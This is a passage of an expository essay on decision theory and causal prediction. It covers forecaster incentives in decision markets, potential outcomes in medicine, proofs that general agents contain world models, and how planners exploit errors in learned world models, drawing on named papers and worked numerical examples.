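Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, set a standard for agents that doesn't mention what untaken options would have paid. The agent faces a long series of decisions. Each time, it chooses an option and estimates its reward. It also considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent has to meet two conditions:

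- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it gets.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent keeps testing it by doing what it recommends. It can go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose an agent like this faces the two bills repeatedly, and one hypothesis always recommends the ten and predicts a payoff of $10. If the agent takes the five and expects $5, the hypothesis predicts more, so the agent has to test it by taking the ten, even if it has a spurious proof that the ten is worthless. The test pays exactly $10, so the agent can't keep rejecting the hypothesis and has to raise its estimate to $10. Since it isn't allowed to overestimate on average, it also has to earn $10 on average, which means taking the ten almost every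 time.

Oesterheld and colleagues also discuss an offer designed to punish agents for reasoning about untaken options. One option always pays 50 cents. The other pays $1 if the agent's program, when run on this same problem, chooses the 50 cents, and nothing if it doesn't. An agent that takes the 50 cents could hold its program's choice fixed and conclude that the other option would have paid $1. But it can never get that dollar, because if it takes the other option, its program has not chosen the 50 cents. An agent that meets the two conditions learns to take the 50 cents and to expect no more.

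These guarantees hold only in the long run, and the agent may do badly at first. The second condition can also be dangerous. If a hypothesis keeps predicting a large reward for pressing a button that destroys the world, the agent eventually has to press it.

Rewarding accurate predictions about the options an agent takes doesn't ensure that its predictions about other options are reliable. In *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, Benson-Tilsen describes an agent that gets its predictions from a kind of betting market, where simple programs bet on what would happen under each action. The market scores only their bets about actions the agent actually took, and gives more influence to the programs that do well. Benson-Tilsen says the scheme "probably suffers from spurious counterfactuals". A program that wrongly predicts that taking $10 would be worthless loses nothing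 as long as the agent keeps taking $5 instead, and the scheme doesn't require the agent to try taking the $10.

### Paying for forecasts

Human advisers can exploit the same gap for money. Suppose a manager is choosing between two projects, and her adviser knows that A has a 50% chance of succeeding and B has a 5% chance. She takes whichever project he says is more likely to succeed. She then fines him by the quadratic score, which is the square of the difference between his forecast for that project and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0.

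If he is honest, she chooses A. His forecast of 0.5 will be off by 0.5 whatever happens, so his fine is 0.5² = 0.25. If he instead says that A has no chance of success and B has a 5% chance, she chooses B, and his expected fine is 0.05 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.05² = 0.0475. The lie reduces his expected fine by about four-fifths, but it also lowers her chance of success from 50% to 5%. She never discovers the lie because she never tries A and his forecast for B was honest.

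The economist Robin Hanson proposed using markets to make decisions in 1999, with a separate market in forecasts for each option. The markets for the options not taken would be void. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that this gives forecasters a reason to mislead. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, give the example of a manager hiring one of two developers. The market forecast is that developer A has a 60% chance of finishing on time and B has an 80% chance. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%. If he reports his true beliefs, the manager hires B and he earns nothing, because he hasn't improved the forecast for B. If he instead pushes the forecast for B below 70%, the manager hires A, and he profits from correcting the forecast for A.

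Chen and colleagues prove that a manager can make honesty the uniquely best policy for each forecast only if every option has some chance of being taken. Suppose that, given the current forecasts, she will certainly not take B. Two experts who agree about A but disagree about B would then expect the same payment for any given report, so no payment scheme can make honesty uniquely best for both.

Taking B occasionally is not enough by itself. The manager also has to divide each fine by the probability she gave to the option she took. The table shows the adviser's expected fine in the example above if he is honest and if he reports 0 for A:

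| Manager's method | Honest adviser | Adviser who reports 0 for A |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the project with the higher forecast | 0.25 | 0.0475 |
| Take it 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time | 0.230 | 0.093 |
| The same, but divide the fine by the chance that she would take the project | 0.298 | 0.548 |

In the second row, the adviser still does better by lying, even though the manager sometimes tries A. In the third, dividing the fine by the chance that she takes the project exactly offsets how rarely she takes it. A fine that is ten times as large but applies a tenth as often has the same average, so the adviser's expected fine is the sum of his fines for both forecasts, whichever project he steers her towards. He therefore cannot lower his expected fine by lying about either project.

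The manager keeps the adviser honest by taking the worse project 10% of the time, which lowers her chance of success from 50% to 45.5%. She could take it only 1% of the time, but then she would have to multiply the adviser's fine for the prediction about it by 100. An honest adviser who gave B a 5% chance would then be fined 0.25 if the manager took B and it failed, and 90.25 if it succeeded. In the market version, Chen and colleagues show that the manager's worst-case loss grows without limit as the chance of taking some option approaches zero.

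She will also be tempted to ignore her own rule, because once she has honest forecasts, she would do better to take A for certain. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) studies a decision maker who chooses her own rule for approving what an expert reports on, and finds that the best rule for her removes the expert's incentive to be honest.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes competition between forecasters as another possible remedy. It scores them so that whatever one gains, the others lose. The decision maker takes an option they disagree about if there is one, and otherwise the option with the best forecast. Each forecaster then does best by being honest, so they agree and she takes the best option without any randomness. But if the forecasters make even tiny errors, they will disagree about almost every option, and her choice will not depend on what she wants.

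A decision maker can avoid these problems by asking for a recommendation instead of predictions about every option. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) show that, for a broad class of preferences, she can pay a single expert so that he recommends the option she would most prefer, and she can then take that option every time.

Oesterheld and Conitzer show in *Decision Scoring Rules* that such payments amount to giving or selling the adviser shares in the project. Suppose success is worth $100,000 to the manager, and she gives the adviser 1% of whatever she makes. He can expect $500 if she takes A and $50 if she takes B, so he recommends A. If she also offers to sell him shares at a range of prices, he will buy those that cost less than he thinks they are worth, which reveals how much he expects A to make.

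According to Oesterheld and Conitzer, she can't give him a positive incentive to reveal anything more about A without distorting his recommendation. If she also paid him for predicting other details, such as how widely the results might vary, he would have a reason to recommend whatever was easiest to predict. She learns that he thinks B is worse than A, but not how likely he thinks B is to succeed.

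## Can predictions learned from past behaviour guide new choices?

Most predictions about options come from records of what happened when other people took them, and honest records can mislead as badly as a lying adviser. Suppose a hospital has treated 1,000 patients for the same illness, half of them mild cases and half severe. Its doctors gave surgery mostly to the severe cases and tablets mostly to the mild ones. The numbers are invented:

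| Recoveries | Surgery | Tablets |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 95 of 100 (95%) | 360 of 400 (90%) |
| Severe cases | 240 of 400 (60%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| All patients in the records | 335 of 500 (67%) | 400 of 500 (80%) |
| If every patient had the treatment | 77.5% | 65% |

Surgery works better for both mild and severe cases. Patients who took tablets recovered more often overall only because doctors gave tablets mostly to people who were likely to recover anyway. A new doctor who has to pick one treatment for everybody should use the last row.

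Write A for the treatment, O for recovery and S for how severe the case is. The third row gives the probability of recovery among patients who in fact received A:

P(O | A) = Σ P(O | A and S) × P(S | A)

The last row gives the probability of recovery if someone gave A to everyone. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes "do(A)" for such an intervention:

P(O | do(A)) = Σ P(O | A and S) × P(S)

The formulas differ only in their weights. Among surgery patients, 20% were mild cases, so the first formula gives 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 60% = 67%. Among all patients, 50% were mild, so the second gives 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% = 77.5%.

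In the records, other doctors' choices of treatment were correlated with how ill their patients were. But if the new doctor will give all her patients the same treatment, her choice is no evidence of how ill any of them is, so evidential and causal decision theorists both recommend surgery rather than tablets.

She can use the second formula only if someone recorded how severe each case was, and only if severity came before treatment. She can't tell from the table whether it did. The same numbers could have arisen if the doctors had assigned treatments at random and the "severe" row counted patients who caught an infection afterwards. The numbers would then favour tablets, because the infections would be part of the effect of surgery.

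### Patients who looked safe

Zezulka and Genin, in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, describe a medical case that draws on a 1997 study from Pittsburgh. Researchers train an algorithm to predict which pneumonia patients will die, so that doctors can decide whom to admit to hospital and whom to treat at home. The algorithm predicts a lower risk of death for patients with asthma than for other patients, which is surprising, since both diseases affect the lungs. Their risk was lower because doctors had always sent them straight to intensive care, where they did well. If doctors started admitting only the patients with high predicted risk, they would send the asthmatics home.

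Statisticians describe this with potential outcomes, which are the outcomes a person would have under each option. Let Y¹ be what would happen to a patient in intensive care and Y⁰ what would happen at home, and let D be 1 if the patient goes to intensive care and 0 otherwise. The outcome in the records is then

Y = Y¹D + Y⁰(1 − D)

Suppose that 5% of asthmatics would die in intensive care and 25% at home, and that doctors have been sending 95% of them to intensive care. The algorithm correctly predicts that 6% of them will die (0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 25%), and it would pass any test on past records. But a doctor who takes 6% to be the risk of death for an asthmatic sent home underestimates that risk by a factor of about four.

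### Predictions that change what happens

The prediction about asthmatics is self-defeating, because it becomes false when doctors act on it. Doctors would notice the error, since patients they thought safe would start dying. A self-fulfilling prediction is harder to catch. In Zezulka and Genin's other case, based on Austria's employment service, an algorithm predicts which newly unemployed people will stay out of work for a long time. If caseworkers regard the people at highest risk as hopeless and give the training places to others, the high-risk people stay unemployed and the predictions look very accurate. In earlier work on Swiss data, Zezulka and Genin found that high-risk workers had been less likely to get into the most effective programmes, though they stood to benefit most from them.

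A forecaster might try to allow for her own influence by looking for a forecast that will come true once people have reacted to it. Suppose doctors admit a share of asthmatics equal to four times the risk she reports, up to 100%:

| Reported risk of death | Share admitted | Share who die |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 24% | 20.2% |
| 13.9% | 56% | 13.9% |
| 25% | 100% | 5% |

Only the middle forecast comes true, but it leads to almost three times as many deaths as the last one. So if truth means that a forecast matches what ends up happening, it is the wrong goal, even when the forecast stays true after people react to it.

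Some researchers conclude that forecasters should report whatever prediction leads to the best results. Zezulka and Genin object that this turns advice into manipulation. Caseworkers who notice that someone has shifted the risk scores to steer them will second-guess the scores. People who disagree about whom to help also can't use such scores to settle their disagreement, because the forecaster has already built her own answer into them.

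They recommend predicting potential outcomes instead. "This patient is low risk" could mean that she is low risk whatever the doctor does, or only if he does what doctors usually do. If the forecaster says that 25% of such patients would die if sent home and 5% if put in intensive care, the doctor knows the risk of each option. Both figures can stay correct however he uses them. In the table above, 25% correctly predicted how many asthmatics would die if sent home, although it was a bad forecast of how many would actually die.

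This works only if announcing the prediction doesn't change the potential outcomes. Doctors who hear that a patient will do well in intensive care might look after her less carefully, and a patient who overhears a poor prognosis might respond worse to treatment. Zezulka and Genin think such effects are usually small when the people who decide on the treatment are not the people who give it. That seems more plausible for job training than for a hospital ward.

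Potential outcomes are also hard to estimate, because the statistical methods assume that the records include everything that affected both the treatment and the outcome. For this reason, Thomas Grote and Oliver Buchholz argue for sticking to ordinary forecasts. These are good enough when the choice doesn't affect the thing being forecast, as with the walker, whose umbrella has no effect on the rain. When the choice does affect it, a rough estimate of the potential outcome may be more useful than an exact ordinary forecast. In the pneumonia case, a doctor would do better with a guess that 15% to 35% of asthmatics would die at home than with the exact figure of 6%.

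### Which relations have to stay fixed

Economists met this problem early, because governments ask them what untried policies would do. In 1944 Trygve Haavelmo gave the example of a car on a flat, dry road. A driver can test the car to find an accurate relation between how far he presses the accelerator and how fast the car goes, which is enough for driving on that road at a chosen speed. The relation will fail if some part of the engine changes, but the laws of mechanics will still hold. Haavelmo called a relation more autonomous the more such changes it would survive.

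Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that the relations economists relied on when advising governments were not autonomous enough, because new policies change how people behave. The same problem can arise in a shop. Suppose a shop normally sells 100 coats a week at $100 each, and sold 300 in each of a few surprise sale weeks at $80. The manager decides to hold a sale in the last week of every month. From her records, she predicts that revenue over four weeks will rise from $40,000 to $54,000. But customers soon learn to wait for the sale. If she now sells 20 coats in each ordinary week and still sells 300 in the sale, she takes only $30,000. Her records came from sales that customers did not expect, so they were a good guide only to another surprise sale.

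It doesn't follow that she needs a complete theory of how people shop. By Jacob Marschak's maxim, which dates from 1953, she needs only those relations, or combinations of relations, that stay fixed under the policies she is comparing. One of his examples was a taxed firm deciding how much to produce. Imagine a baker who pays a tax of $1 a loaf and knows from experience what she earns each day after tax:

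| Loaves baked | Profit with a $1 tax | Profit with a $2 tax |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $200 | $100 |
| 150 | $240 | $90 |
| 200 | $250 | $50 |

If the tax will stay at $1, the middle column is enough, and she should bake 200 loaves. She doesn't need to know how much of her profit depends on the price of flour and how much on her customers. If her own tax is going up to $2, she also needs to know that the increase takes another dollar from each loaf, and she should bake 100. But if every bakery in town will pay the higher tax, her rivals may raise their prices, and she can't predict her profit without knowing how her customers would respond.

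How robust a prediction must be therefore depends on the agent's options. *Econometric Causality*, Heckman's 2023 lecture notes, defines structural parameters as ones that are invariant to a class of interventions, "not necessarily all interventions". This is Woodward's invariance, limited to the interventions the agent is considering. In the pneumonia case, the death rates at home and in intensive care have to be the same whichever patients the doctor admits, but they need not be the same in another country. The overall death rate among asthmatics does not meet this condition, because it depends on the decision the doctor is making.

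In computer science, a world model is a learned function that predicts what state will follow an action. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), such a model has to capture only the properties that matter for its purpose.

The manager can't determine from Marschak's maxim or her sales figures which of her relations will stay fixed. The maxim also doesn't cover what to do if a relation holds only roughly. *Econometrics For Decision Making* describes how Haavelmo himself struggled to work out what it means for decisions that models can at best approximate reality.

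### What an adaptable agent must have learned

The baker needs only one column of figures because she faces one decision. An agent that has to do well under many different changes needs to know more. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that chooses well whatever changes someone makes to its environment, as long as it is told what the change is. They prove that anyone who could see how such an agent would choose after each change could work out which of the things that affect how well it does cause which others, and with what probabilities.

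The walker with her umbrella illustrates the proof. She takes it whenever rain is more than 50% likely. Suppose we tell her that a machine has some chance of keeping the sky clear and otherwise won't affect the weather. We raise that chance until she leaves the umbrella at home, which happens at one in six. At that point the chance of rain must be 50%, so without the machine it must be 60%, because 5/6 × 60% = 50%. If she always chooses optimally, 60% is the true probability and not just her opinion. Richens and Everitt repeat this with changes to every variable to recover the whole causal structure.

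The theorem makes strong assumptions. The agent has to choose optimally after every local change to every variable, including random mixtures of changes. Its decision also must not affect its environment. Carrying an umbrella meets this condition because it doesn't change the weather, but most things people do affect their environment. The theorem also excludes finely tuned environments, in which some cause never affects the average result. If the agent's choices are slightly worse than optimal, the recovered probabilities are slightly wrong, and weak causal links may be missing. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions do affect their environment, such as a robot that moves around a factory and handles tools.

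Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who transfers to a ward where the patients have all had an unfamiliar treatment. She can't experiment on them, so to do well she has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how those diseases cause the symptoms she sees. They also prove the converse, that an agent with an accurate causal model can find good policies after any such change. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) applies this idea to a planner that is not told what has changed. The planner represents possible changes as interventions on a causal model and updates its beliefs about which has occurred.

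But few agents could do well after every possible change. A doctor who stays on one ward might choose well for years by relying on relations that would fail anywhere else. The theorem doesn't show that any one of her choices requires a causal model.

### Many goals in one environment

In a second theorem, the environment stays the same and the goals vary. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue sequences of up to n subgoals. For each goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They show how to extract from its choices an estimate P̂ of the true probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

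|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

To get the estimate, they offer the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose a robot must commit at the start to aiming for a sticky door to open either at most six times in its next ten tries or more than six times. It picks "more than six". Offered "at most seven" or "more than seven", it picks "at most seven". So the door probably opens about 70% of the time.

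If the true probability is 50%, an agent that always does as well as possible on goals of up to 51 steps must make choices that reveal it to within 10 percentage points. An agent that does only half as well as possible must manage goals of 101 steps for the same accuracy. But an agent can be competent at all these goals and still be badly wrong about how likely a rare disaster is. If an outcome has a one in 1,000 chance, the first agent's error could be about 0.6 percentage points, six times the true probability.

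The theorem doesn't apply to agents that care only about the next step, and Richens and colleagues prove that no such theorem could. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to bring about what it wants, but its choices needn't reveal how likely that is. This fits Marschak's maxim, since a single choice between two bets requires less knowledge than a long plan.

An agent that can pursue many goals may know less about causes than one that can cope with many changes. In a factory where a warning light and an alarm always come on together, a robot can plan well around both without knowing which one sets off the other. It would need to know this if someone might disconnect one of them.

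Richens and colleagues assume that the agent sees the complete state of its environment, that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, that every state can be reached from every other, and that the agent never acts at random. They tested agents in an environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

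Two replies weaken these assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment or act at random, though a random agent must do more than half as well as the best possible agent. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires agents to do well only on average, which helps explain why the experiments worked. Nayebi also proves that an agent that can't see everything must remember whatever it needs to tell apart situations with different prospects. But its choices may no longer reveal how the hidden parts of the environment work, because different hidden workings can lead to the same behaviour.

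All these theorems show that the information is present in the agent's choices but, as Richens and colleagues say, not that the agent uses it to plan. The theorems also apply only to goals the agent is good at, and Nayebi adds that no theorem can guarantee that an agent will draw distinctions its goals never test.

### What would have happened to Alex

Even a perfect model of what each action would lead to leaves some questions unanswered. Bodik (2026), in *Retrospective Counterfactual Prediction by Conditioning on the Factual Outcome*, imagines a hospital patient, Alex, who does not get a treatment. Afterwards, someone asks how he would have done with it. This differs from asking how patients like Alex do with the treatment, because we now know how he did without it, which tells us something about him.

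The forum post *What is a Counterfactual* breaks the reasoning into three steps: infer the background facts from what happened, change the action, and predict the result. The first step causes the trouble. Suppose a perfect trial shows that 60% of patients recover with a drug and 40% without it. Alex did not get the drug and did not recover. The trial is compatible with all three of these possibilities:

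| Patients who would recover | Possibility 1 | Possibility 2 | Possibility 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With or without the drug | 40% | 24% | 0% |
| Only with the drug | 20% | 36% | 60% |
| Only without the drug | 0% | 16% | 40% |
| Neither way | 40% | 24% | 0% |
| Chance that Alex would have recovered with it | 33% | 60% | 100% |

A larger trial couldn't narrow this down, because no patient can both take the drug and go without it on the same occasion. Bodik proves that the answer depends on how a patient's two potential outcomes are related, which the data don't show. His method relies on experts to suggest a plausible correlation between them, and he recommends checking how much the conclusion changes across a range of correlations. He reports that in more than 30 real datasets the correlation was always positive and typically above 0.5, which makes the third possibility unlikely for most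 treatments.

A court may need to answer the question about Alex to decide whether a doctor's negligence harmed him, but a doctor choosing for the next patient does not need to answer it. In all three columns, the patient has a 60% chance with the drug and a 40% chance without it, so the doctor should give the drug. When she decides, neither outcome has happened yet, so she has no outcome to infer anything from.

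The first of two qualifications concerns patients who come back. *Counterfactuals for the Future* considers choices about people whose hidden traits persist. If Alex falls ill again and his hidden traits determine how he responds, he will not recover without the drug, and his chance of recovering with it is 33%, 60% or 100%. If side effects are half as bad as recovery is good, the doctor should withhold the drug if his chance is 33% and give it if his chance is 60% or 100%. But how Alex will respond is now a question about the future, and she can investigate it by giving the drug to other patients who failed to recover without it.

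The other concerns what the doctor values. In the third column, 40% of patients would recover without the drug but not with it. If she thinks it is worse to cause a patient not to recover than to allow it, she may want to know which column is right before she treats anyone. An agent who cares only about how many patients recover does not need to know this.

### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

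A program that learns by imitating people can confuse the two formulas from the start of this section without anyone noticing. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. A program learns from records of an expert who always knows where the prize is and opens that box, but the records leave out what the expert knew.

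In every record, the box that the expert opened contained the prize, so the program correctly learns that P(prize | A) = 1 for each box. When it has to choose without information about where the prize is, it opens a box at random and predicts with certainty that it will find the prize. The correct probability is P(prize | do(A)) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion.

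An error that does little damage in one prediction about a box can grow over a series of actions. Suppose a program learns from doctors' records, which leave out a blood test the doctors had seen. The doctors gave antibiotics to patients with bacterial infections and sent patients with viruses home to rest. The program has no data showing which kind of infection a new patient has, and happens to prescribe antibiotics. It then treats its own prescription as evidence that the infection is bacterial. When the patient fails to improve, it does what the doctors did when a bacterial infection failed to improve, and prescribes a stronger antibiotic. If it had treated its prescription as an intervention, it would have treated the lack of improvement as a sign of a virus.

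The problem disappears if the program can see everything the expert used to choose. If it can see the blood test, the prescription gives it no further information about the infection, and the two formulas give the same result. Ortega and colleagues add that an observation often contains enough information to infer what the expert knew, which makes the problem less severe. Having the program imitate only successful cases does not help, because the expert with the boxes succeeded every time.

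They would fix this by having the program learn from the effects of its actions and never from the fact that it took them. They show that a program can learn to do this from suitable training signals. But the program also needs information about what caused what in its training records. If opening a box had made the prize appear in it, predicting the prize every time would have been correct.

Today's language models often write out their reasoning before they act, so earlier parts of their own output can influence what they do next. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a test of this on a task involving a grid. The researchers interrupted a model's reasoning at 240 points and added a sentence saying that, on looking at the grid again, the model's second-favourite move was the correct one. They then made it choose immediately. Their main analysis covers the 201 cases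 in which the added sentence named a different move from the one the model had gone on to make without it:

| Probability the model was giving to the move it later made | How often it switched to the move in the added sentence |
|---|---|
| Below 70% | 100% |
| 70% to 85% | 92.5% |
| 85% to 95% | 90% |
| 95% or more | 62.5% |

The researchers also tried a similar sentence that named no move, and concluded that the switching came mainly from what the added sentence said, not from the extra text. The grid had not changed, so the sentence gave the model no new information about which move was best. Still, switching here is a milder fault than the one in the box example, because the sentence was worded as a report of a second look at the grid. A model that had really taken a second look would have been right to switch.

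## What happens when a planner searches through its own learned predictions?

A planner searches for actions whose predicted outcomes score best. Like the house-hunter who chose the shortest of fifty estimated journeys, it tends to pick actions whose predictions are too favorable. But a computer planner may compare thousands of predictions from a world model, many of them about actions nobody has tried.

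In a simulated task called Wall, an agent has to reach a goal in one of two rooms connected by a door. The planner gets an image of the current scene and an image of the goal. Its world model, DINO-WM, turns each image into a long list of numbers and predicts how a sequence of moves would change them. The planner scores each plan by the distance between the predicted final numbers and the goal image's numbers, so a plan with a small predicted distance should end near the goal.

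### The cross-entropy method

Planners often search with the cross-entropy method, which Reuven Rubinstein first developed for estimating the probabilities of rare events. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested a version with these steps:

1. Draw 300 sequences of 25 actions at random, using a bell curve for each action.
2. Use the world model to predict where each sequence leads, and work out its cost.
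3. Keep the 30 sequences with the lowest cost.
4. Find the average and the spread of each action among those 30, and use them as the bell curves for the next 300 sequences.
5. After 30 rounds, return the average as the plan.

The planner compares 9,000 sequences in all. As a simpler example of how the search narrows, suppose a robot has to choose only how hard to push a puck so that it stops on a line. It first tries 300 pushes with an average strength of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. If the model predicts that a push of 8 would be perfect, the 30 with the best predicted results will lie between about 7.2 and 8.8. The next 300 will therefore have an average of about 7.9 and a standard deviation of about 0.4, and after a few more rounds almost every push will be very close to 8. If the puck actually needs a push of 6, the search will still settle on 8, and more rounds will only bring it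 closer to that wrong answer.

### Why selection favours error

A planner can go wrong even if its predictions are right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that if people take estimates at face value and choose the option with the highest one, they should expect it to be worth less than its estimate. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes their example of three options that are all worth exactly 0. If each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the three will be 0.85 too high on average. With more options, the overestimate grows:

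| Number of equally good options | Average overestimate of the best-looking one |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 |

The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values are further apart, because luck then has less influence on which one looks best. Smith and Winkler confirmed this in a 2007 correction to their paper.

If the options are equally good, choosing an overestimated one leads to disappointment but no other harm. The harm comes when some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose an agent knows that a familiar option is worth exactly 1. She also has 100 unfamiliar options, all really worth 0, and her estimates of their values have errors with a standard deviation of 1. At least one unfamiliar option will almost certainly look better than the familiar one, so she will choose an unfamiliar option and get 0 instead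 of 1.

Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods. If the agent has reason to expect unfamiliar options to be worth about 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5, she should divide each of those estimates by five. An estimate of 2.5 then becomes 0.5, and she keeps the familiar option. But to do this she has to know roughly how large her errors are, and a world model's predictions often come without that information.

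Similar plans tend to have similar prediction errors, so searching 9,000 sequences is less of a problem than making 9,000 independent guesses would be. But this similarity also lets the cross-entropy method home in on an error. If one sequence scores well because of a mistake in the model, the next round will include many sequences like it, and some of them may score even higher because of the same mistake.

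A planner that searches through its own learned predictions can choose actions that look good only because the world model is wrong about them, which researchers call model exploitation. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of an agent that passes through walls in an imagined maze. Even if the model is right about 99% of moves, a search for the shortest route will favour any route through a gap that the model has wrongly left in a wall. Similarly, in several runs in *PlayWorld* (2026), training a robot's controller inside a world model led it towards actions that scored well in the model but were poor or nonsensical in reality.

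### More search, worse plans

A longer search can produce a worse plan. Tian and colleagues tested this on 148 Wall problems by carrying out the planner's current plan in the simulator after every round. The success rate rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the predicted cost kept falling. At least one round produced a working plan for 122 of the 148 problems, but the final plan after 30 rounds failed on 64 of those.

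They repeated the test on thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner, using three world models that other researchers had released. Some combinations used a second planner, MPPI, which takes a weighted average of all the candidates instead of keeping only the best. Seven of the thirteen lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had already solved. These are some of the results:

| World model and task | Planner | Problems solved in some round | Of these, failed by the final plan |
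|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 111 | 75 (68%) |
| DINO-WM, Wall | Cross-entropy | 122 | 64 (52%) |
| LeWM, moving a two-jointed arm | Cross-entropy | 137 | 64 (47%) |
| LeWM, moving a cube with a robot arm | Cross-entropy | 152 | 25 (16%) |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | Cross-entropy | 104 | 15 (14%) |
| LeWM, another two-room task | Cross-entropy | 165 | 12 (7%) |
| DINO-WM, simple maze | Cross-entropy | 50 | 0 |

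Tian and colleagues compare the failing plans to adversarial examples, which are inputs optimised to fool a classifier. They adjusted a mosaic of coloured blocks until an image classifier gave it a 99% probability of being a tabby cat, though it looks nothing like one.

They also measured how well the model ranked plans at different points in the search on Wall, by carrying out 50 candidate plans from the same round. In round 10, on average 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates was real. By round 20 only 44% was real, so the planner was choosing mostly on model error.

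The worst losses came from an error in the training data for Wall. In the images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but in the recorded positions it moves only one. The model learned from both and underestimated by half how far an action moves the agent, so the search chose moves that were too large. The model's error on held-out data looked normal, so an ordinary accuracy test did not reveal the problem. When Tian and colleagues retrained the model on corrected positions, the success of the final plan rose from 39% to 82%. The faulty positions don't explain the losses on the cube task, which has different training data.

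Limiting the planner to normal-sized moves helped less. It raised success on Wall to 52% but slightly lowered it on the cube task, where almost all the moves were already normal-sized. On that task, the search had combined ordinary moves into sequences whose outcomes the model predicted incorrectly.

The model's own predictions are little help in identifying which plans will fail. Tian and colleagues' results imply that if we took one failing plan and one working plan at random and guessed that the one with the higher predicted cost would fail, we would be right 51% of the time on Wall and 55% on the cube task, hardly better than chance. Guessing that the plan with the less familiar predicted ending would fail was right less than half the time. No score they computed from the predictions was right more than 63% of the time. The search has already selected plans whose predicted endings are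 close to the goal, so the predictions for failing plans look as good as those for working ones.

### Reading the actions back

Tian and colleagues found a better way to use the predictions. They trained a small network on the recorded data to infer the actions that led from one state to the next. During planning, they applied it to each pair of consecutive predicted states and compared the inferred actions with the planned ones. Suppose a plan contains five moves that add up to 10 units to the right, but the model predicts a change that normally results from moving 5 units. The planner then penalizes the plan for the mismatch.

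The network estimates only the total of each block of five moves, because the same moves in a different order usually lead to the same place. On the two-room task it predicted these totals almost perfectly, but a network that estimated each individual move did no better than guessing the average.

| Success rate | Wall | Cube | Two rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final plan after 30 rounds | 39% | 64% | 77% |
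| Plan from the best single round | 56% | 68% | 80% |
| Final plan with the check | 76% | 79% | 81% |

The check added at most 3.1% to planning time and didn't require changing the world model. On Wall, it did almost as well as retraining on the corrected positions. Searching three times as many candidates per round without the check did not help significantly; the planner's success rate on Wall was 45%.

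But passing the check doesn't show that a plan will work. The check changes the planner's choice only if the failing plan fits its own prediction sufficiently worse than the working plan does. If lower scores are better, and the failing plan has a predicted score of 2 and the working plan 3, the failing plan's penalty has to be more than 1 larger. A plan can also fit its prediction perfectly and still fail. Suppose a robot closes its gripper beside a cube and the model predicts that the cube will rise with it. The predicted arm movements may match the planned actions exactly, so the plan would receive little penalty.

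### Retraining on failures

In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, Sommer and Schilling (2026) trained a planner to improve its own plans, which reduced the predictions it needed per decision from 9,000 to nine. When they examined its failures on the cube task, they found that one of their two world models predicted that the cube would attach to the arm after grasps that missed it. A better search could not have fixed this, because it would only have been better at finding such grasps.

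Sommer and Schilling therefore let the planner act in the simulator, recorded 3,600 episodes, mixed these equally with the original data, and retrained the world model and then the planner. Success rose from 92.7% to 95.0% with one world model and from 85.3% to 93.3% with the other. Doing nothing counts as a success in 56% of these episodes, so the planner's share of the possible improvement over doing nothing rose from 83% to 89% with the first model and from 67% to 85% with the second. On the validation tasks, a second round of retraining helped the second model but not the first. They say that retraining reduces exploitation but doesn't eliminate it.

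World models may predict success too often. In *MiraBench* (2026), a video model had to predict a robot's failed attempt to lift a milk carton, but it generated a successful one. The researchers blame training data that consisted mostly of successes.

Adding arbitrary failures to the training data may not be enough. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) took recordings of robots succeeding, changed some of the actions, such as by loosening the grip or releasing an object early, and ran the changed versions to see which failed. They then retrained the models on the results. Before retraining, their main model rated 80% of 484 known failures as likely successes. Four retrained versions rated between 30% and 43% of them that way. On a real robot arm, predictions looked more like success than failure for 27 of 30 failed attempts before retraining and 10 of 30 afterward.

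A model retrained on the same number of fresh failures by the robot's own controller rated successful actions only 0.014 higher than failing ones on average, compared with 0.124 for the model that had learned from the changed recordings. This is probably because a fresh failure shows what one action led to, but not what a different action would have led to from the same starting point. The changed recordings supply that comparison, which an agent needs in order to choose between actions.

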